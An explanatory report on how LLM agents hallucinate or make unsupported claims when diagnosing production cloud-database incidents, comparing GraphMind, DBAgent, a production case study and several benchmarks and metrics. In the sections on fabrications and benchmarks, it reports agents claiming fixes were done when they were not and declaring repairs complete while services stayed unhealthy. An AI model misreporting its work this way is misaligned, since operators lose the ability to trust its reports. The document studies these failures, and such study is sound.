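# Hallucination and grounding failures when LLM agents diagnose production cloud-database incidents

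## What does an AI agent do when a cloud database fails?

A cloud database is a database that a provider such as Microsoft or Huawei runs on its own machines and rents to customers. An incident is an unplanned failure or slowdown that someone must diagnose and end, usually while customers wait. Since 2023, researchers and providers have been building agents to do part of that work. An agent here is a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, inside a program that lets it query the failing system, read the results and query again before it writes a report. The report names a cause and usually recommends a fix.

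A language model can state a cause it has made up as confidently as one it has checked. Engineers call a made-up cause a hallucination, and they call a claim grounded when observations from the investigation support it. An operator who is about to restart a server on an agent's advice needs to know whether the diagnosis is grounded, but often can't tell from the wording.

### Engineers, telemetry and runbooks

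Large providers divide incident handling into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's records. An automatic monitor or a customer reports a problem, and triage sends it to a team. The engineer on call for that shift, whom Microsoft calls a Designated Responsible Individual (DRI), then looks for the cause and acts to stop the damage.

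The engineer relies on telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself. *LLM As DBA* (Zhou, Li and Liu, 2023) divides telemetry into logs, metrics and traces. Logs are records of events, such as an error or a slow query. Metrics are aggregate numbers, such as the share of processor time in use each minute. Traces follow a request through its execution, which helps the engineer find the workload at fault. Telemetry is rarely complete. For example, operators of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, generally leave its slow-query log off on live systems because it can produce so much data.

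Engineers also have written runbooks, or troubleshooting guides, that tell them which query to run for a given error and what to try next. Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues write in *SuperDRI* that these guides take a lot of work to maintain, go out of date as the database changes and miss the long tail of rare failures. These criticisms are a large part of the case for using agents.

### Why databases are hard to diagnose

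Much of the evidence in a database incident does not last. Databases use locks to let many users change data at once. A transaction, which is a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all, holds a lock on each row it has changed until it ends, and other transactions must wait to change that row. A lock can delay many other transactions and be gone a second later. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows the coding agent Claude Code through eight database incidents at a large technology company, in which the agent repeatedly started investigating after the lock had gone. In one incident, transactions had blocked one another (a deadlock). The database had recorded in full which transactions were waiting for which, but the application's logging had cut off part of that record, and the agent could access only the application's log.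 Reading the source code was not enough to determine which of the possible sequences of events had occurred.

The alarm may also come from a component far from the fault, because a single failure can cascade across many components (*Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, 2026). One alarm can have many causes. For example, high processor usage may come from many users committing changes at once or from massive calculations (Zhou, Li and colleagues, *D-Bot*, 2023). In cloud services, customers, called tenants, share the same infrastructure, so one tenant's batch job can slow another's queries. These complications make investigations long. At Huawei, tuning a slow query takes 8.4 rounds of diagnosis on average, with 6.2 tools and 27 metrics to compare (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *DBAgent*).

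### From "LLM As DBA" to production

In January 2023, *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on more than 40,000 Microsoft incidents. That August, *LLM As DBA* (a DBA is a database administrator) applied the approach to databases. It proposed D-Bot, an agent that extracts procedures from manuals, calls monitoring tools and backtracks from dead ends. The paper also reports an early example of hallucination. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the database's metrics without D-Bot's other components and found that it often "makes up" reasons. In one test, the real fault was a badly nested query, but GPT-4 picked up sorting operations in the logged queries and attributed the fault to sorting large amounts of data, without investigating further. The full D-Bot followed in December 2023, with a benchmark of 539 anomalies.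 Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GaussMaster*, later described a Huawei assistant in production use at banks, including the Agricultural Bank of China, and named hallucinated commands as a risk. DBAgent went into production the same year, and Microsoft published its account of GraphMind in May 2026.

GraphMind and DBAgent provide most of the evidence on how often agents go wrong in this work. *GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that turns the records of 1,330 past incidents into a map of problems and remedies, which an agent uses to choose its next query. The system, which the team demonstrated as SuperDRI, runs in four production database services. The field study covers 194 conversations that on-call engineers started over 12 weeks.

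DBAgent is Huawei's agent for its cloud data warehouse, a database for large-scale analysis. Chen and colleagues trained a fairly small model by trial and error on replayed incidents, rewarding it for correct answers and for queries that narrowed down the cause. In 2025 DBAgent was used with Huawei's internal business software and then at a large Chinese bank. In both places it acted as an adviser with read-only access.

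### Loops, retrieval and graphs

Both systems work in a loop, which Chen and colleagues call Think–Act–Observe. The model writes a short note on what to check next, and the program around it runs a query or another tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a query. DBAgent can also report that it doesn't have enough evidence and pass the incident to a human.

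A model's training doesn't cover everything it needs, partly because documentation for commercial databases is often private. Zhou and colleagues found that general-purpose models often either failed to answer banks' questions about Huawei's GaussDB or answered from knowledge of other databases, such as PostgreSQL. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages from manuals or past tickets that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input before it writes. In DBAgent, the model chooses when to search and what to search for, and the search typically returns the five closest passages.

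A knowledge graph stores such material as a network of short entries with labelled links. GraphMind uses a version called a workflow graph, in which the main entries are problems and actions. A link can mean that one problem causes another, that an action resolves a problem, or that one action leads to the next. An agent can start at an entry for query timeouts and follow the links to the checks engineers made in earlier incidents and the steps that worked.

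Neither kind of retrieval lets the agent observe the current failure. A past ticket can suggest where to look, but it can't show whether the table in question lacks an index now.

### One incident, step by step

Chen and colleagues print an abridged ticket from Huawei's service that records a human expert's diagnosis. DBAgent's list of tools makes it fairly clear how an agent would make the same diagnosis. The latency, processor load, open transaction and missing index come from the ticket, but the agent's steps between them are illustrative.

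At 22:17 on 2 June 2025, users reported that queries that normally took about 300 milliseconds were taking more than 15 seconds. The agent starts with that symptom and a list of tools with their descriptions. The expert looked at recent changes and listed three possible causes, the first being a large transaction whose locks were blocking other work. A model's first note would be similar.

The agent can check processor load with one call to `Get_System_Metrics`, giving the metric type and a start and end time around 22:17. The raw result is a long series of numbers, so DBAgent first runs it through a statistical routine that looks for spikes and trends, and the model reads that processor usage on the primary node was stable and below 60%. The expert took this as ruling out resource exhaustion, but it rules out only the processor. A saturated disk can stall a database whose processor is half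 idle, so a careful agent would call the same tool again for disk and memory.

Next come the locks. PostgreSQL has a view called `pg_stat_activity`, with one row per server process in PostgreSQL's own description, and the expert consulted it here. An agent would reach it through a tool that sends something like this:

```sql
SELECT pid, state, xact_start, query
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE xact_start IS NOT NULL
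ORDER BY xact_start;
```

The oldest open transaction is listed first. In the ticket, it belonged to process 12845 and had gone more than 40 minutes without committing, which would have made its changes final and released its locks. The `state` column helps identify the cause, but the printed ticket omits it. Fujitsu's documentation shows a sample row with the state `idle in transaction` and the query `begin;`, which the view returns when an application has opened a transaction and then sent no further statements. The state `active` would mean that the database is still executing a statement. A forgotten transaction points to a bug in the application, while a statement that has run for 40 minutes points to a problem with the query or the table.

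The expert concluded that the `batch_id` column had no index. An index is a lookup structure, and without it the database may have to read the whole table to find the rows of a single batch. That would explain a transaction that runs for 40 minutes and holds its locks throughout. An agent needs two more results to support this conclusion. `Analyze_Query_Plan` shows how the database executes the statement, and its output would include a full scan of a large table. `Get_Schema_Info` returns details of the table, and would list no index on `batch_id`. The agent then calls `Knowledge_Base_Search` to fetch the standard remedy and writes a report that identifies the missing index and recommends adding one.

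An agent that skipped the plan and the schema could print exactly the same report.

### Finding the cause and stopping the damage

A diagnosis explains why an incident happened, while a mitigation ends or limits its effects and may leave the cause in place. In the `batch_id` incident, an engineer could terminate process 12845 to release the locks and let the waiting queries through, but the problem could return with the next batch. Adding the index removes the cause, but Chen and colleagues point out that an index that speeds up one query can slow down a write-heavy workload.

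Pinto reports a case where a team stopped the symptom without fixing the cause. A program kept running out of memory and crashing until the team raised its memory limit. The code still loaded an entire marketing audience into memory at once, and stopping the crashes exposed a lock problem that they had hidden.

Models can miss the cause of an incident by restating the symptom. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that treats root cause and mitigation as separate tasks, includes a failure in file uploads. The tested model correctly named file upload as the affected component, which the engineer already knew, but blamed a generic problem in a "backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that spreads requests across servers.

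### Grounded is not the same as true

Four terms describe how an agent's statements stand to the evidence. The examples suppose an agent at work on the `batch_id` incident.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded claim | Evidence that the agent gathered in this investigation supports it | "Process 12845 has had a transaction open for over 40 minutes", after the query on `pg_stat_activity` |
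| Unsupported step | A claim or proposed action for which the gathered evidence gives no support, whether or not it is right | "The table has no index on `batch_id`", before any look at the table |
| Fabrication | An unsupported step that asserts something invented, or something that evidence already in view contradicts | "The processor was saturated", with the reading of under 60% in view |
| Evidence-consistent error | A wrong hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen | "The application forgot to commit", when the agent knows only the transaction's age |

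The claim about the missing index happens to be true, and an experienced engineer might guess the same from the symptom. It is still unsupported, because nothing the agent has read so far distinguishes this table from one that has the index. A grounded claim can also be false. Pinto's agent began one investigation in a test environment when the failure was in production. Any number it read there was a real observation, but a claim about the incident based on that number could still be wrong.

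Claims about causes are harder to ground than claims about readings. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026), a paper from Oracle, distinguishes between claims that a tool has observed, such as processor usage above 95% on a given node at a given time, and claims that the model has inferred, such as that this "likely caused the downstream latency spike". Reports mix the two, and readers cannot tell them apart unless they are labelled. The `batch_id` report also mixes them. An agent can look up the transaction's age and confirm that the index is missing, but no database view records what caused the latency. The best test of the causal claim is whether latency returns to 300 milliseconds after the fix.

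Researchers also define fabrication differently. Pinto counts a claim only if it contradicts evidence the agent already has. Chen and colleagues also count inventions, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. The broader definition suits an operator better, since advice based on a nonexistent tool is no more useful than advice that contradicts a reading.

Evidence-consistent errors are hard to classify because a guess can fit the evidence without being supported by it. For example, a 40-minute transaction fits both a forgotten commit and a missing index. If nothing the agent has seen favours its wrong guess over the alternatives, the guess may also be an unsupported step. Pinto separates evidence-consistent errors from fabrication because the remedies differ. An agent that contradicts its own readings needs better grounding, while one that guesses sensibly from incomplete evidence needs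 access to the rest. Pinto counted no fabrications among the agent's wrong hypotheses in the eight incidents, but Pinto also directed the agent and classified the errors alone. The closest case to fabrication came three days before the period of those incidents began, when the agent reported a fix as done although it had never reached the code.

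## How do unsupported steps get into a diagnosis?

An agent can introduce an unsupported claim when it queries the failing system, reads the result, settles on an explanation or reports what it has done. Some of these errors occur because the agent couldn't get the evidence it needed, and others because it misread evidence it had. Researchers disagree about which cause matters more. The answer affects whether an operator should spend money on better access to data, a better model or a better program around the model.

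### Empty results

The most common failed query runs without an error and returns nothing. Zhu and colleagues measured this on 100 incidents, in which SuperDRI ran 957 queries against live telemetry. On the first attempt, 735 of them (76.8%) succeeded. The other 222 failed for these reasons:

| Failure | Queries |
|---|---|
| Zero rows returned | 138 |
| Table or other entity not found | 36 |
| Semantic error | 20 |
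| Syntax error | 11 |
| Timeout | 6 |
| Column not found | 5 |
| Type mismatch | 3 |
| Authentication error | 2 |
| Limits exceeded | 1 |

An agent can tell from an error message that its query failed, but an empty result is ambiguous. The event may never have happened, or the agent may have asked about the wrong hour, mistyped the database's identifier, picked the wrong table, or run the query after the provider deleted the data. A crashed component also stops writing logs, so a lack of errors can be a symptom.

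Suppose the agent in the `batch_id` incident searches PostgreSQL's slow-query log for statements that took more than ten seconds. Operators usually leave that log off, so the search finds none. The agent could then write that no slow statements ran that evening, even though users were waiting more than 15 seconds for their statements to finish.

SuperDRI retries an empty query with a different time range, filter or table. These retries recovered data in 48 of 107 cases (44.9%). A separate routine that adapts queries to each telemetry cluster's layout recovered 38 of 77 (49.4%). Together they raised the share of successful queries to about 86%.

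These figures don't show what the empty results meant. Some of the 59 queries that the retries failed to recover may have correctly returned nothing, for example if the agent was looking for deadlocks in an hour that had none. And if the agent retries a query with a wider time range until rows appear, those rows may belong to an earlier problem, but the query still counts as recovered.

Zhu and colleagues don't report how often SuperDRI took an empty result as proof of absence. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) counted a similar error. They gave a general-purpose research agent 500 simulated failures in a test train-booking application made up of many small services, and let it query the telemetry in SQL. The agent misidentified the faulty service 50 times when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 times on Qwen 3.5. It had read silence, flat readings or missing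 data as a sign of health in 30.0% of Sonnet's misdiagnoses and 44.2% of Qwen's. Qwen also abandoned a source of evidence after an error or an empty result in 12.5% of its misdiagnoses, which Sonnet never did.

A badly specified query can also seem to reveal a fault that isn't there. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark of failures in cloud systems, gives the example of an agent that tests a connection on the wrong port. The connection fails because the port is wrong, but the agent may report a network fault.

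### Truncated and expired evidence

When part of the evidence is missing, the agent may fill in the rest. In the deadlock that Pinto describes, the truncated log showed one process waiting for a lock on a row, but not which process held it. The agent couldn't work out how to prevent the deadlock, so it wrote code to retry the work whenever one occurred. It wrote in a code comment that the rollback between attempts would discard "only the orchestration state". But the rollback also discarded uncommitted work from an earlier step, and the next read failed with an error that the same hotfix had just removed elsewhere in the program.

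Providers also keep telemetry for only a limited period. Zhu and colleagues examined GraphMind's least useful production conversations and attributed 35% of the failures to queries that returned nothing because the data had expired. Another 20% were cases that needed restricted systems or other teams' data, and the rest came from gaps in the workflow graph. These percentages describe about 15 conversations at most, so they give only a rough idea of how often the problem occurs in production.

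### Past incidents mistaken for the present one

In another of Pinto's incidents, a round of marketing messages failed to go out because a cleanup job had deleted some rows after the program read them but before it tried to update them. The agent said it had found "the smoking gun", a frozen store of customer attributes. That problem was real, but it dated from late September and was unrelated to the current failure. A checker that verified only that the cited data was real would have passed this diagnosis. To catch the error, it would have had to compare the dates of the two problems.

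Lu and colleagues found that in 26.0% of Sonnet's failures and 51.9% of Qwen's, the agent never compared the system with its healthy state before the incident, so it could mistake a long-standing oddity for part of the failure. Retrieving past tickets adds to this risk, because a ticket that resembles the current incident already states a cause.

Agents sometimes keep their first explanation even when later evidence contradicts it. Sonnet did this in 28.0% of its failures, and Qwen in 34.6%. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* reports that investigations with this kind of fixation were at least 45% less likely to reach a correct answer than those without it. That study tested open-weights models of 3 to 104 billion parameters, most of them much weaker than current ones, and used GPT-5 to label the errors.

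### The loudest symptom

It is easy to blame the wrong component in a database incident, because waiting queries raise the alarm while the transaction blocking them may look idle. Lu and colleagues describe a case where a slow disk on one storage node of a distributed database slowed responses in the services that depended on that node. The agent blamed an advertising service that constantly produced anomalies, and never looked at the storage layer. A comparison with the advertising service's normal behaviour would have shown that these anomalies were usual for it.

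In the train-ticket tests, the agent relied too heavily on the most conspicuous anomaly in 42.0% of its failures with Sonnet and 32.7% with Qwen. Sonnet, the stronger model, failed about half as often as Qwen, but its failures were no less likely to involve this error.

### Invented tables, connections and causes

Models sometimes refer to things that don't exist. In SuperDRI's test, 36 queries named a table or other entity that the system could not find, and 5 named a missing column. Some of these names may have been real but used in the wrong place, since Microsoft's telemetry clusters differ in layout and tables are added and removed. Either way, the agent gets an error and can try again, so an invented table is one of the easier fabrications to catch.

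A model can also write invented details directly into its report. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* lists several kinds, including alerts that appear nowhere in the evidence and made-up tool outputs that the model then treats as real. In a workflow that alternated reasoning with tool calls, the smallest Qwen model in the study, with 4 billion parameters, used its tools to explore the map of the system in only 23.4% of runs. It still had to state the path along which the failure had spread. On one of the two datasets, only 2% of its answers included a path whose connections all existed, even with three attempts per answer, compared with 73% for Llama 3.3, a larger model.

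More capable models also invent causes. Lu and colleagues gave the agent a fixed list of states that a service could be in, and it named a state outside the list in 82.0% of Sonnet's failures and 20.2% of Qwen's. Sonnet failed less often, so this happened in about 41 of 500 runs for Sonnet and 21 of 500 for Qwen. These counts could include sensible descriptions that didn't use the list's wording. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to Sonnet's greater readiness to form new hypotheses, which also helped it find the right service in 90.0% of cases, compared with 79.2% for Qwen.

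### Fixes reported as done

An agent can also be wrong about its own work. In Pinto's near-fabrication, the agent reported a fix that had not been applied to the code. It discovered this in a later turn, when it found the bug still in the same file.

Agents on the newest models often declare success too early. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran 3,000 attempts to repair live applications with ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The faults included wrong database permissions and connection limits. Twelve of the 20 tasks had more than one fault. In 595 attempts at these tasks, agents carried out only part of the reference repair, but they declared the repair complete in 549 (92%) of them.

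Across all tasks, agents declared success in 756 failed attempts while the service was still outside its healthy limits. In 340 attempts, the agent had taken every action in the reference solution and failed only because the service hadn't recovered, usually due to leftover damage such as a backlog of jobs or duplicate records.

The agents could read the application's metrics and logs throughout, so they could have checked. More reasoning made little difference. Among the eight models with five comparable reasoning-effort settings, the success rate was 39.2% at the lowest setting and 43.8% at the highest, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

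### Eight incidents in one production system

Pinto's study (November 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such errors develop in real database incidents. It covers eight incidents that occurred within ten days in a system that sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, SMS and email. The record includes 27 sessions, about 3,000 tool calls and the code's change history.

Pinto marked a hypothesis in the transcripts as retracted if the agent later withdrew it or a later code change corrected it. Each retracted hypothesis or fix is a "false start", which Pinto classed as either an evidence-consistent error or a fabrication.

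Five incidents depended on concurrency, meaning the way that simultaneous operations interacted, and all five began with a false start. Of the other three, the agent fixed two at the first attempt and relieved only the symptom in the third. The five concurrency-dependent incidents went as follows:

| Incident | False start | Actual problem | Missing access | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
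| Summary lock | Save the status earlier | A job was waiting for a lock that it held itself | Live view of locks | None |
| Pair lock | Check whether the unlock had worked | The program closed a transaction and lost the connection that held the lock | Live view of locks | The code contradicted the first guess |
| Slow throughput | Six causes in turn, starting with slow checks before sending | A cap on how much work each retry pass could do | Live throughput metrics | The agent didn't inspect the cap in the configuration |
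| Deleted rows | An old fault in the attribute store | The cleanup job deleted rows that the program was about to update | A clear indication of which environment it was in | Fixation on a past cause |
| Deadlock retry | Roll back between attempts | The rollback discarded uncommitted work | Full deadlock report | Misunderstood what a rollback does |

Wrong guesses took a long time to rule out because the agent usually had to deploy a fix to find out whether it worked. Each deployment took about twelve minutes, and then the team had to watch live traffic. The agent wrote 22 code changes as fixes for the eight incidents, though it eventually reached the right diagnosis for all of them.

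Pinto classed none of these false starts as fabrications. But a guess can fit the evidence without being supported by it, and the team deployed several such guesses to production.

### Missing access or poor reasoning?

Pinto argues that the agent was limited mainly by how little access it had to the state of the production system. It could read the whole codebase and run the program locally, but some logs were behind a browser login it couldn't pass, and a person had to run the SQL queries it wrote for the production database.

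The summary lock is the clearest case. The agent's first fix was a reasonable guess, and none of the data it could access would have refuted it. To see which statement was blocking the others, the agent had to write a probe that read PostgreSQL's `pg_locks` view, then deploy the probe to production.

If Pinto is right, a larger model would help less than a safe, read-only way to query the production database. Pinto also proposes a recorder that keeps lock waits and full deadlock reports, and a replay system that reproduces the concurrent load in production.

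The evidence for ranking access above reasoning is weak, though. All five incidents had an access gap and four also had a reasoning error, so the counts differ by only one incident. Some of the access gaps are also debatable. In the incident with the deleted rows, the agent had no clear sign that it was in the test environment, but it could switch to production itself, and a person ran 25 database queries for it. In the throughput incident, the decisive cap was in a file that the agent could have opened at any time.

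Pinto, a company employee who had directed the agent, was also the only person to label the errors, and used Claude Code to help analyse the transcripts. DeepSeek, an open-weights model that the company encouraged for its low cost, served about 79% of the calls, and Claude Opus served about 17%, but Pinto did not record which model produced which hypothesis. Pinto acknowledges that a frontier model might have avoided some of the reasoning errors. A fair test would use the same model to replay the same incidents with and without the extra access.

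The case for improving access doesn't depend on the ranking. In the four mixed incidents, evidence from production eventually exposed the agent's mistake, and the agent would have reached that evidence sooner with better access. Expired or restricted data also accounted for more than half of GraphMind's failures.

### Errors with the telemetry available

Benchmarks can test Pinto's argument because they usually give the agent all the recorded telemetry, so agents should do well on them if access is the main limit. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues ran five models on OpenRCA, a set of 335 failures from telecom, banking and online-market systems with 68.5 gigabytes of metrics, logs and traces. Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the component, time and reason all correct in only 12.5% of cases.

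Kim and colleagues sorted the errors in all 1,675 runs into 12 types, using Claude Code to label them and people to verify the labels. A run could contain several types. Six of them concern how the agent gathered or used evidence:

| Error | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreted what the data meant | 71.2% |
| Skipped a relevant metric or component | 63.9% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% |
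| Relied on only one kind of telemetry | 26.9% |
| Analysed the wrong time window | 23.3% |
| Did not check a finding against another source | 18.6% |

Kim and colleagues call the most common error "hallucination in interpretation", in which the agent retrieves real numbers but builds a coherent story that the numbers don't support. The wrong time windows came mainly from confusion over time zones. A seventh type of error arose between the agent's two parts, a Controller that plans the investigation and an Executor that writes and runs the code. In 3.4% of cases, counted by step instead of by run, the Controller misunderstood what the Executor's results represented.

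All five models misinterpreted data in at least 66% of their runs. Kim and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the agent framework, the program around the model, which all five shared. They first tried to reduce the errors with better prompts, testing Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 banking tasks. One prompt required a hypothesis for every category of metric. The agent then searched more widely but misread what it found about as often as before. Another prompt described the common errors and told the agent to avoid them, but the agent mentioned the warnings in its notes and then made the same mistakes.

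Changing the framework worked better than changing the prompts. Originally the Executor returned only a written summary, so the Controller couldn't check whether the code had followed its instructions. Kim and colleagues had the Executor return the code and full output as well, and gave the Executor more of the Controller's reasoning. Communication errors fell by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. But on what appear to be 41 banking tasks, the number of correct diagnoses rose only from 0 to 2 for GPT-5 mini, from 1 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 2 to 3 for Solar Pro 2. The comparison with prompting is also uneven, because the prompts targeted poor exploration and misreading, while the framework change targeted miscommunication.

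Testing five models in one framework can't show that the framework causes their errors, since the models may share a weakness. Lu and colleagues varied both the framework and the model. With Qwen as the model, nine frameworks found the faulty service in 42.6% to 79.6% of cases, so the framework matters. But the three best frameworks scored within two points of each other, and switching one of them from Qwen to Sonnet added almost eleven points. On a second benchmark, changing the framework altered the mix of errors more than changing the model did. Kim and colleagues therefore seem to be right that a framework shapes an agent's errors, but they seem to understate the model's effect.

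Prompts may also be more useful than Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests. Lu and colleagues built an add-on called DiagGuard, which uses prompts and tools to show the agent what data exists before its first query and to make it audit its reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across the 14 configurations they tested. In a separate test, the auditing part alone added 4.1 points. With DiagGuard, agents abandoned a source after a failed query in 4.7% of runs, down from 15.1%. DiagGuard did not reduce misreadings of what a signal meant, such as confusing the service that made a call with the one that received it. These occurred in 11.8% of runs without it and 13.6% with it.

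## How are unsupported steps counted, and what do expert raters add?

GraphMind's published hallucination rate is 3.8%, and DBAgent's is about 5%. These rates are not directly comparable because the two teams counted different things, and neither rate is the share of an agent's statements that lack support. Database experts could measure that share, but so far they have mostly rated how good or useful a diagnosis was.

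### Three definitions

| Study | What counts as a hallucination | Out of what | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMind | A conclusion that no executed diagnostic step supports | All conclusions | Not stated |
| DBAgent | An investigation that contains fabricated content | All investigations | Qwen3-235B, a language model |
| Pinto | A hypothesis that contradicts evidence already in view | Hypotheses and fixes that later proved wrong | Pinto |

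Zhu and colleagues define GraphMind's rate as the fraction of conclusions "not grounded in executed diagnostic evidence". The word "executed" rules out past tickets as support. The measure is close to a count of unsupported steps, but it covers only conclusions, so an agent could misreport several readings along the way and still score zero if its final answer had support. Zhu and colleagues list the rate among their automated metrics but don't say what model or program judged the conclusions.

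Chen and colleagues define DBAgent's hallucination rate in two ways. Their problem statement bases it on whether tool observations support the claims in the final report. In the experiments, which produced the 5% figure, Qwen3-235B reads each whole investigation and gives a single yes or no on whether it contains fabricated content, such as a nonexistent API or knowledge-base fact. The judge can check for fabrications by comparing the investigation with DBAgent's list of tools and the sources of its knowledge-base entries.

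The same judge also applied a test called "Reasoning & Argumentation", which an investigation passes only if its intermediate conclusions follow logically from earlier observations, with no unsupported jumps. DBAgent failed about 10% of the time, twice the share that the judge flagged for hallucination. The 10% is the more relevant figure for an operator who wants to know how often DBAgent goes beyond its evidence. Both figures depend on a judge from the same Qwen3 family as the models in the test, and three of the competing agents ran on the same model as the judge.

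Pinto's count is the narrowest because it covers only the false starts described earlier. It excludes lucky guesses, since nobody had to withdraw them.

The choice of unit also changes the result. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being fabricated, an investigation with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one fabrication (1 − 0.99²⁰), and one with 50 claims has a chance of about 40%. A rate per investigation therefore penalises an agent for being thorough. By the same arithmetic, a fabrication rate of 5% per investigation would correspond to about 0.26% per claim if each investigation had 20 claims.

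### One report, four scores

Suppose an agent investigates the `batch_id` incident from the beginning of this report and writes five statements, ending with its conclusion.

| Claim | What the agent had seen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Processor usage on the primary node stayed below 60% | `Get_System_Metrics` returned these readings | Supported |
| Disk activity was normal | `Get_System_Metrics` returned normal disk readings | Supported |
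| Process 12845 has had a transaction open for over 40 minutes | `pg_stat_activity` listed it | Supported |
| No session is waiting for a lock | `pg_locks` listed 14 waiting sessions | Contradicted |
| Queries are slow because the table has no index on `batch_id` | Neither the query plan nor the table's schema | Unsupported |

The report's hallucination rate depends on the measure:

| Measure | Count | Score |
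|---|---|---|
| Claims without support | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Claims that contradict evidence in view | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Conclusions without support | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Claims that cite invented tools or sources | 0 of 5 | 0% |

GraphMind's definition gives 100%. DBAgent's is harder to apply. Chen and colleagues' examples all involve something invented, and this agent invented no tool or source, so the judge might pass the investigation. But a judge who counted the false statement about locks as fabricated content would flag the whole investigation.

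The 40% is easy to manipulate. The agent could lower its score to 20% by adding another five accurate readings, without changing its conclusion.

A grader who checked only the final answer would find no error, because the expert's ticket also lists a missing index as the cause. Under DBAgent's main measure, its success rate, a diagnosis passes if it has the right cause and an acceptable remedy, regardless of the diagnostic process.

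The unsupported conclusion matters most to an operator deciding whether to add the index. The false statement about locks also matters, because it hides the quicker mitigation of ending process 12845.

### A conclusive answer is not a working fix

Zhu and colleagues define GraphMind's "mitigation reach" as the share of incidents in which the agent finished with a conclusive output instead of halting early. An output counts even if it is wrong or nobody applies the fix. GraphMind's 98.5% reach on its main test therefore means that it almost always produced an answer, not that it mitigated 98.5% of the incidents.

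This measure rewards guessing. Imagine 100 incidents, 20 of which can't be diagnosed because the telemetry has expired. An agent that stops on those 20 has a reach of 80% and no unsupported conclusions, while an agent that guesses has a reach of 100%, with 20% of its conclusions unsupported. DBAgent can report insufficient evidence and call a human. An operator would want it to do this, but it would presumably lower DBAgent's reach.

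Two other GraphMind measures are easy to misread. "KQL successes" counts the queries per incident that returned any rows (KQL is the language Microsoft engineers use to query telemetry). As with SuperDRI's retried queries, those rows may be irrelevant. "Usefulness" is a score from 1 to 5 that a language model gives after comparing the recommended actions with the engineers' resolution log. An agent can score well by recommending what engineers usually do, even if it hasn't checked that the action suits this incident.

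### Two experts and nineteen incidents

Zhu and colleagues also had two domain experts review investigations of 19 incidents, the most the experts had time for. GraphMind and a comparison agent, which retrieved summaries of past incidents instead of a workflow graph, had each investigated every incident. The experts did not know which agent had produced which investigation.

GraphMind averaged 4.95 out of 5, with 18 perfect scores. The comparison agent averaged 3.68, with five perfect scores. Eighteen fives and one four average 4.95, so the published figures are consistent with a single score per incident. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the two experts disagreed, and the figures don't show it.

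Nineteen incidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 19 runs from about 74% to 99.9%, so the true share of perfect scores might be only three in four. For five out of 19, the interval is about 9% to 51%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the experts' preference for GraphMind is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the experts rated quality and did not count hallucinations, so a report could earn a five despite an unsupported remark that didn't affect the outcome, and a cautious report could lose points for being incomplete even if the agent had checked every statement in it. Their main complaints about the comparison agent were incorrect query conditions and unfinished investigations. Incorrect conditions can lead to unsupported conclusions, but the review doesn't show how often they did.

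### Twelve weeks of production use

Experts gave much lower scores in production. Of the 194 conversations in the field study, 143 ran on GraphMind's own orchestration, the program logic that controls when the model retrieves, queries and stops. Domain experts scored 62 of those 143 for usefulness, averaging 3.10 out of 5. Of these 62, 34% scored 4 or 5 and 21% scored below 3.

Zhu and colleagues also classified the outcomes by hand:

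| Outcome | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Definitive root cause | 16 | 26% |
| Useful evidence that advanced the investigation | 44 | 71% |
| Nothing actionable | 2 | 3% |

They combine the first two rows to report that 97% of conversations produced actionable results. That fairly describes an assistant that helps an engineer investigate. But in 71% of conversations the engineer still had to establish the cause, so the 26% is more relevant to anyone hoping to act directly on the agent's diagnosis.

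The drop from 4.95 in the blind review to 3.10 in production doesn't show that GraphMind got worse. Reviewers compared two agents' work on the same incidents side by side, which may have made the better one look close to perfect. In production, engineers chose when to ask for help, and they may have asked more often when they were stuck. The scores also measured different things, overall quality in the review and usefulness in the field study. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 62 conversations, and that choice could have raised or lowered the average.

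The field study gives little information about unsupported steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute 45% of the failures to gaps in the workflow graph and the rest to the expired telemetry and restricted data described earlier, so they classified none as hallucinations. Perhaps there were none, but an engineer might have found a plausible, unsupported diagnosis useful, and an analysis of low-scoring conversations would then have missed it.

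### How experts rated DBAIOps and D-Bot

Other database studies used expert ratings that assess evidence more directly. In *DBAIOps*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had people score reports from a system that combines a knowledge graph with a reasoning model. Their "HEval" score gives 30% weight to finding the root causes, 30% to reasoning that follows database principles, and 40% to authentic evidence, meaning that the metrics the report cites exist in the data.

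With DeepSeek-R1 671B, the largest model tested, DBAIOps scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on four database systems. The same model without the graph scored between 0.45 and 0.78. D-Bot, which could be tested only on PostgreSQL, scored between 0.35 and 0.50, depending on its model.

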